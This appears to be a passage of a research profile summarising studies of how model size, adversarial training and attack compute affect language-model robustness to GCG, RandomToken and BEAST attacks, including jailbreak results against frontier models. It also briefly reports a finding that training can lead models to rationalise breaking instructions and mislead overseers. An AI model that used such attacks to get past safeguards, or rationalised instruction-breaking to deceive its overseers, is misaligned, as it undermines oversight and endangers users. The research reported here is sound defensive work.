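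### How adversarial training changes the picture

Developers rarely release a model without some safety training, so the team next tested a defence. Adversarial training consists of repeatedly attacking a model and training it on the attacked examples with the correct answers. In this study it worked as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on 2,000 clean examples.
2. Attack the model using its training examples, and keep the original labels.
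3. Add 200 of the attacked examples to the training set.
4. Train the model on the enlarged set, then measure the attack success rate on separate examples.
5. Go back to step 2, for up to 30 rounds in total.

Gleave explained in his talk that the clean examples stay in the training set because a model trained only on attacked ones loses the ability to do the original task. Attacked examples make up half of the set after ten additions and three-quarters after 30.

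The team adversarially trained the six smallest models, which have up to 909 million parameters, and the effect of size became much clearer. Larger models became robust after fewer rounds and levelled off at a lower attack success rate. This order held almost everywhere, apart from an irregularity between the two smallest models on IMDB. Results for RandomToken were similar to those for GCG. Size still mattered less than adversarial training, since a small model with the training was more robust than a large one without it.

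The team did not find a formula for robustness like the ones that predict a language model's general performance. One difficulty is that an attack success rate must fall between 0% and 100%, so differences between models shrink near either end. The six models also cover only about two orders of magnitude in size, a narrow range for predicting the robustness of much larger systems.

### Attacks that the model has not trained on

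A developer cannot know which attacks people will use, so a defence has to work against unfamiliar ones too. Howe and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, they trained models against GCG and then ran the same attack for three times as many iterations. This stronger attack succeeded almost every time against undefended models. On IMDB, ten rounds of adversarial training cut its success rate to about 50% for the smaller models and below 20% for the larger ones. On Spam, the rate fell below 30% even for the smaller models.

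The harder test was to train the models against RandomToken and then attack them with GCG. The three models with over 100 million parameters had attack success rates below 25% after only four rounds. The most robust of the three smaller models still had a rate of nearly 70% after ten.

Howe and colleagues suggest that this kind of transfer may emerge once a model is large enough, and that still larger models might resist more kinds of attacks. The evidence for a threshold is thin. They tested no model between 45 million and 124 million parameters, so a sudden jump would look the same as a steep but gradual rise. The smaller models might also have caught up if given more than ten rounds.

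It is also unclear what the larger models learned. The post suggests they might have learned a rule such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. Such a rule would work against both attacks, because both put their tokens in the same place, but not against an attack that put them elsewhere.

### The cost of training larger models

Larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training, but each round costs more. Howe and colleagues give an example in which the smaller model is the better buy. A model with 17.6 million parameters was more robust after eight rounds than one with 44.7 million after four. To compare the costs, they multiply the number of parameters by the number of training batches, each of which contains eight examples:

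- Smaller model: 17.6 million × 2,900 batches ≈ 51.0 billion
- Larger model: 44.7 million × 1,250 batches ≈ 55.9 billion

The smaller model was therefore more robust and took about 9% less compute to train. This calculation leaves out the compute used to generate the attacks, which is probably much greater, since a single attack can require more than a thousand runs of the model. Including it would be unlikely to change which model took less compute. If the compute per attack is proportional to model size, and each round includes the same number of attacks, multiplying rounds by model size gives 8 × 17.6 = 141 for the smaller model and 4 × 44.7 = 179 for the larger one.

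A larger model can still be the better choice, because extra rounds of training help less and less, and the larger models appeared to level off at a higher robustness. According to the post, the team had not shown this higher plateau at equal compute, which would require training the smaller models for many more rounds. The advantage of larger models is clearest when attacked examples are scarce, for instance when people have to write them by hand.

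## The 2025 robustness results and Howe's latest documented position

The 2024 study covered one family of models and two attacks, and the team adversarially trained only the six smallest models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) added a second family and a third attack, and adversarially trained models with up to 11.6 billion parameters. They presented the paper at ICML in Vancouver in July 2025. The paper's main addition is a measurement of the offence-defence balance, which is whether attackers or defenders gain more when both use more compute.

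### The enlarged study

Howe and colleagues kept the ten Pythia models and four classification tasks they used in 2024. They added Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and two harder tasks, Helpful and Harmless. In each new task, the model reads two conversations with a chatbot and picks the one in which the chatbot was more helpful, or more harmless. Reward models in RLHF learn from the same kind of comparison. No model reached 75% accuracy on either task, and the smallest Pythia model scored about 60% on both, where guessing would give about 50%.

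The seventh task, StrongREJECT, is the only one that requires the model to write text. It consists of harmful requests that the model should refuse, and another language model, GPT-4o, judges whether an attack got an answer. Even without an attack, the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused only 56% of the requests, while the 14-billion-parameter model refused 98%. The team therefore attacked each model using only the requests it had already refused, so that its general weakness would not count as a lack of robustness.

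The new attack, BEAST, adds 25 tokens to the end of the text, one at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step. Unlike GCG, it does not need access to the target model's internal calculations. Its attacks may be hard to catch by filtering out improbable text, because BEAST raised the peak improbability of only two of the 21 texts that the team checked.

### Larger models without a defence

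Larger Pythia models were often harder to attack. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But Spam showed no reliable trend, and the attack success rate there was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. Qwen2.5 showed some benefit from size on IMDB and Harmless but none on Spam. These rates are not comparable across all tasks, because the team ran GCG for ten iterations on some and two on others to keep the results away from 0% and 100%.

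On StrongREJECT, robustness rose steadily with model size. Howe and colleagues think this is because the Qwen2.5 models in that test had already undergone safety training, and larger models learn more efficiently from it. They tested only safety-trained models on this task, so the explanation is a conjecture.

Attack compute had a much more regular effect than model size. In 2024, the limits of 0% and 100% had made it hard to find a formula for the attack success rate. The 2025 paper works with odds instead, which have no upper limit. If ρ is the probability that an attack succeeds and κ is the compute spent on it, the results roughly follow

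log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a × log₁₀(κ) + b,

where a and b depend on the model, the task and the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a = 0.5. A hundred times more compute then multiplies the odds of success by ten. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9, so a hundredfold increase brings the odds to 10 to 9, or 53%. Another hundredfold increase brings them to 100 to 9, or 92%.

The value of *a* was usually smaller for larger models, so extra compute helped the attacker less. There were exceptions, such as BEAST on Spam, where extra compute helped more against larger models in both families.

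### Fewer examples, more compute

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean examples usually stayed the same or improved. On Spam, an attack that used a millionth of a model's pretraining compute initially succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used only a hundred-thousandth of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

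Each round used 1,000 examples, regardless of model size. As in 2024, larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, but each round took more compute. This time the team also counted the compute used to search for attacks, and larger models needed more compute overall to reach the same robustness.

In 2024, Howe and colleagues wrote that larger models respond "substantially more effectively" to adversarial training. The more modest 2025 finding was that larger models that started with an advantage kept it, but models of all sizes improved at similar rates.

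### The offence-defence plot

The paper's central plot compares the two sides' spending on the Spam task. The horizontal axis is the compute that the defender has spent on adversarial training. The vertical axis is the compute that an attacker needs per input to reach a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own line. The team built the plot like this:

1. Adversarially train a model, saving a copy after each round and recording the compute spent so far.
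2. Attack the saved copies with GCG, and find how many iterations it takes to reach a 2% success rate against each one.
3. If the rate passes 2% between two iterations, estimate the crossing point. With 1% after 20 iterations and 3% after 21, the estimate is 20.5.
4. Convert the iterations into compute per input and plot the result against the defender's compute.

Fixing the success rate at 2% makes the points comparable, since each one shows the compute an attacker needs to get the same result against a better- or worse-defended model. On logarithmic axes, a line with slope s means that multiplying the defence compute by k multiplies the compute the attacker needs by k to the power s. At a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute doubles the compute the attacker needs. Every model in the study had a slope below 1.

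The table shows what this means for a slope of 0.5, a number chosen only for illustration.

| Defence compute | Attacker's cost at slope 1 | Attacker's cost at slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 2 | × 1.41 |
| × 4 | × 4 | × 2 |
| × 100 | × 100 | × 10 |

A slope below 1 favours the attacker. If the slope is 0.5 and both sides double their compute, for example, the attacker needs only 1.41 times as much compute as before to keep succeeding 2% of the time, and can use the rest to succeed more often.

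The slope does not show which side spends more in total. In his 2024 talk about the project, Gleave said that defenders had to spend orders of magnitude more than attackers. However, a developer does adversarial training once, while an attacker has to spend again on each new input. At a 2% success rate, an attacker would have to try about 50 inputs on average to succeed once.

Gleave's estimate of the slope was more optimistic than the later paper's. He said doubling the compute for adversarial training would double the attacker's cost, a slope of 1. He also said the balance did not change much with model size, because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets. The plot measures only the cost of an attack, not the attacker's gain.

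### Might larger models eventually favour the defender?

The lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left. Higher means that the attacker needs more compute against the same defence compute, and further left means that the defender needs less compute to force the attacker to use the same amount. Howe and colleagues argue that if the lines keep moving this way, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. In the lay summary of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, they expect this only for "significantly larger models" and do not estimate how large.

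This could happen even if the slope stays at 0.5. Suppose a developer uses four times as much compute for adversarial training and also moves to a larger model whose line is ten times higher. The extra training doubles the compute an attacker needs and the larger model multiplies it by ten, so the attacker needs 20 times as much, compared with the developer's fourfold increase in adversarial training. But this advantage would last only as long as the developer kept moving to larger models. If model size stayed fixed, further doublings of compute by both sides would favour the attacker again.

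The best available test is Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which uses the team's released data. Canale registered his analysis plan before looking at any results, then measured how much adversarial training Pythia models needed before GCG, run for 128 iterations, succeeded at most 10% of the time. On Spam, the compute needed grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a tenfold increase in size required about four times as much compute. This was about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. The exponent was 0.35 on IMDB and 0.40 on PasswordMatch. On WordLength it was 0.49, but that estimate was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

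Canale measured only the defender's compute, but the attacker's can be calculated. Each GCG iteration uses compute in proportion to model size, so running 128 iterations against a model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute. The defender's compute rises only about fourfold for the same increase in size, which supports the extrapolation, at least within this range of sizes. This comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model, which makes sense if the developer would have built it anyway.

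There are several reasons not to push this much further:

- The largest model in Canale's analysis has only 2.6 billion parameters.
- Smaller models trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which may have inflated their costs and made the exponent look too low. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87.
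- The exponent seemed to rise with model size, although this could be chance (p = 0.06). If it rose above 1, the cost of defence would grow faster than the cost of running the attack.
- The defender trained against the same attack that the attacker used. When Canale looked at models trained against the weaker RandomToken attack, none of them got GCG's success rate down to 10%.

### Unfamiliar attacks and what changed since 2024

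In the 2024 results, larger models trained against RandomToken resisted GCG much better than smaller ones. In the 2025 results, training on this weak attack helped smaller models more, cutting GCG's success rate against them from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that learning to discount odd endings is enough to help a small model that almost always fails, whereas a larger model that already resists many attacks needs harder examples to improve.

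The two findings don't quite contradict each other, because the 2024 comparison was mainly about how robust the models ended up, while the 2025 comparison is about how much they improved. A small model can improve more and still be easier to attack. But the 2025 result weakens the earlier suggestion that models become able to transfer robustness from one attack to another once they are large enough.

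Models trained against GCG, a strong attack, also became more robust to BEAST, and model size made no particular difference to this improvement.

The 2024 study had also left open whether models were just learning to ignore suspicious tokens at the end of the text. To find out, the team trained models on attacks at the end and then tested them with the attack elsewhere. When the tokens were inserted 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. Large models had therefore learned something more general than a rule about the last ten tokens. But when the team put the tokens at the start, no model was reliably robust. They ran this test only once per model because it was expensive.

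Changing the attack also made the offence-defence slopes worse for the defender. The main plot therefore shows a case fairly favourable to the defender, who knows which attack will be used.

### Corrected estimates and other limits

The team found that its code had sometimes undercounted the compute used when an evaluation ran on several graphics processors, an error that affected only the 11.6-billion-parameter model. All Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a fixed number of attack iterations should use the same share of pretraining compute at every size. Howe and colleagues used this relationship to correct the estimate in their plot of attacks on Spam. Their compute shares for Qwen2.5 are less certain because its developers have not published exactly how much data each size was trained on. The team assumed 18 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for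 the others.

Most of the evidence still comes from classifiers, although companies use these to filter what chatbots receive and produce. The team also studied only one defence in depth. Howe and colleagues note that methods of finding attacked examples that use less compute might change the slopes in the defender's favour, and that companies probably combine several defences.

### Later evidence on size and robustness

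Later studies mostly support the view that size alone is an unreliable defence. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed against Qwen2.5 half the time. Between the 0.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, the compute needed rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for a less compute-intensive attack that uses ready-made prompts. Much of the 20-fold rise comes from running a model about 15 times larger. The ready-made prompts still succeeded 94% of the time against the larger model within ten attempts, so an attacker would have little reason to use GCG.

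The relationship between model size and attack success is even less consistent across model families. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 18.4% against one with 8 billion, and 62.0% against a Mistral model with 7 billion. These models differ in training as well as size, so the figures don't isolate the effect of either.

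Size does not reliably protect reward models either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests three reward models from the same series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that insert extra sentences worked better on larger models. As far as the researchers knew, none of the three had been adversarially trained.

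Attack success also depends on the attacker's capability. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models to attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. Success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This suggests that making a model more capable helps protect it, but that some of that protection is lost when attackers get access to equally capable models.

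Developers can also spend compute after training by letting a model reason longer before it answers. Exploratory results in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggest that this may help more when the underlying model is already robust, since such a model follows its security instructions better under attack. The 2025 plot counts only adversarial training as defence compute, so it leaves out this possible benefit.

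Frontier models in 2026 vary widely in robustness. In July, FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four of them under identical conditions. Those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. In May, FAR.AI had found that low-skill attackers could get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, at least 98% of the time in every area tested. Good results can be misleading if the attacker has not adapted to the defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates in the original tests were near zero.

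### Howe's latest work and role

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (October 2025), Howe and Micah Carroll of the University of California, Berkeley, found that training can lead models to rationalise breaking their instructions, which can mislead the people or systems overseeing them.

Howe's affiliations on that paper are Mila and the Université de Montréal. The most recent dated evidence is FAR.AI's team page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, which in July 2026 listed Howe as a PhD candidate at the same two institutions. The page included Howe among the outside collaborators, and Oskar Hollinsworth and Tom Tseng, two co-authors of the 2025 robustness paper, among the technical staff.
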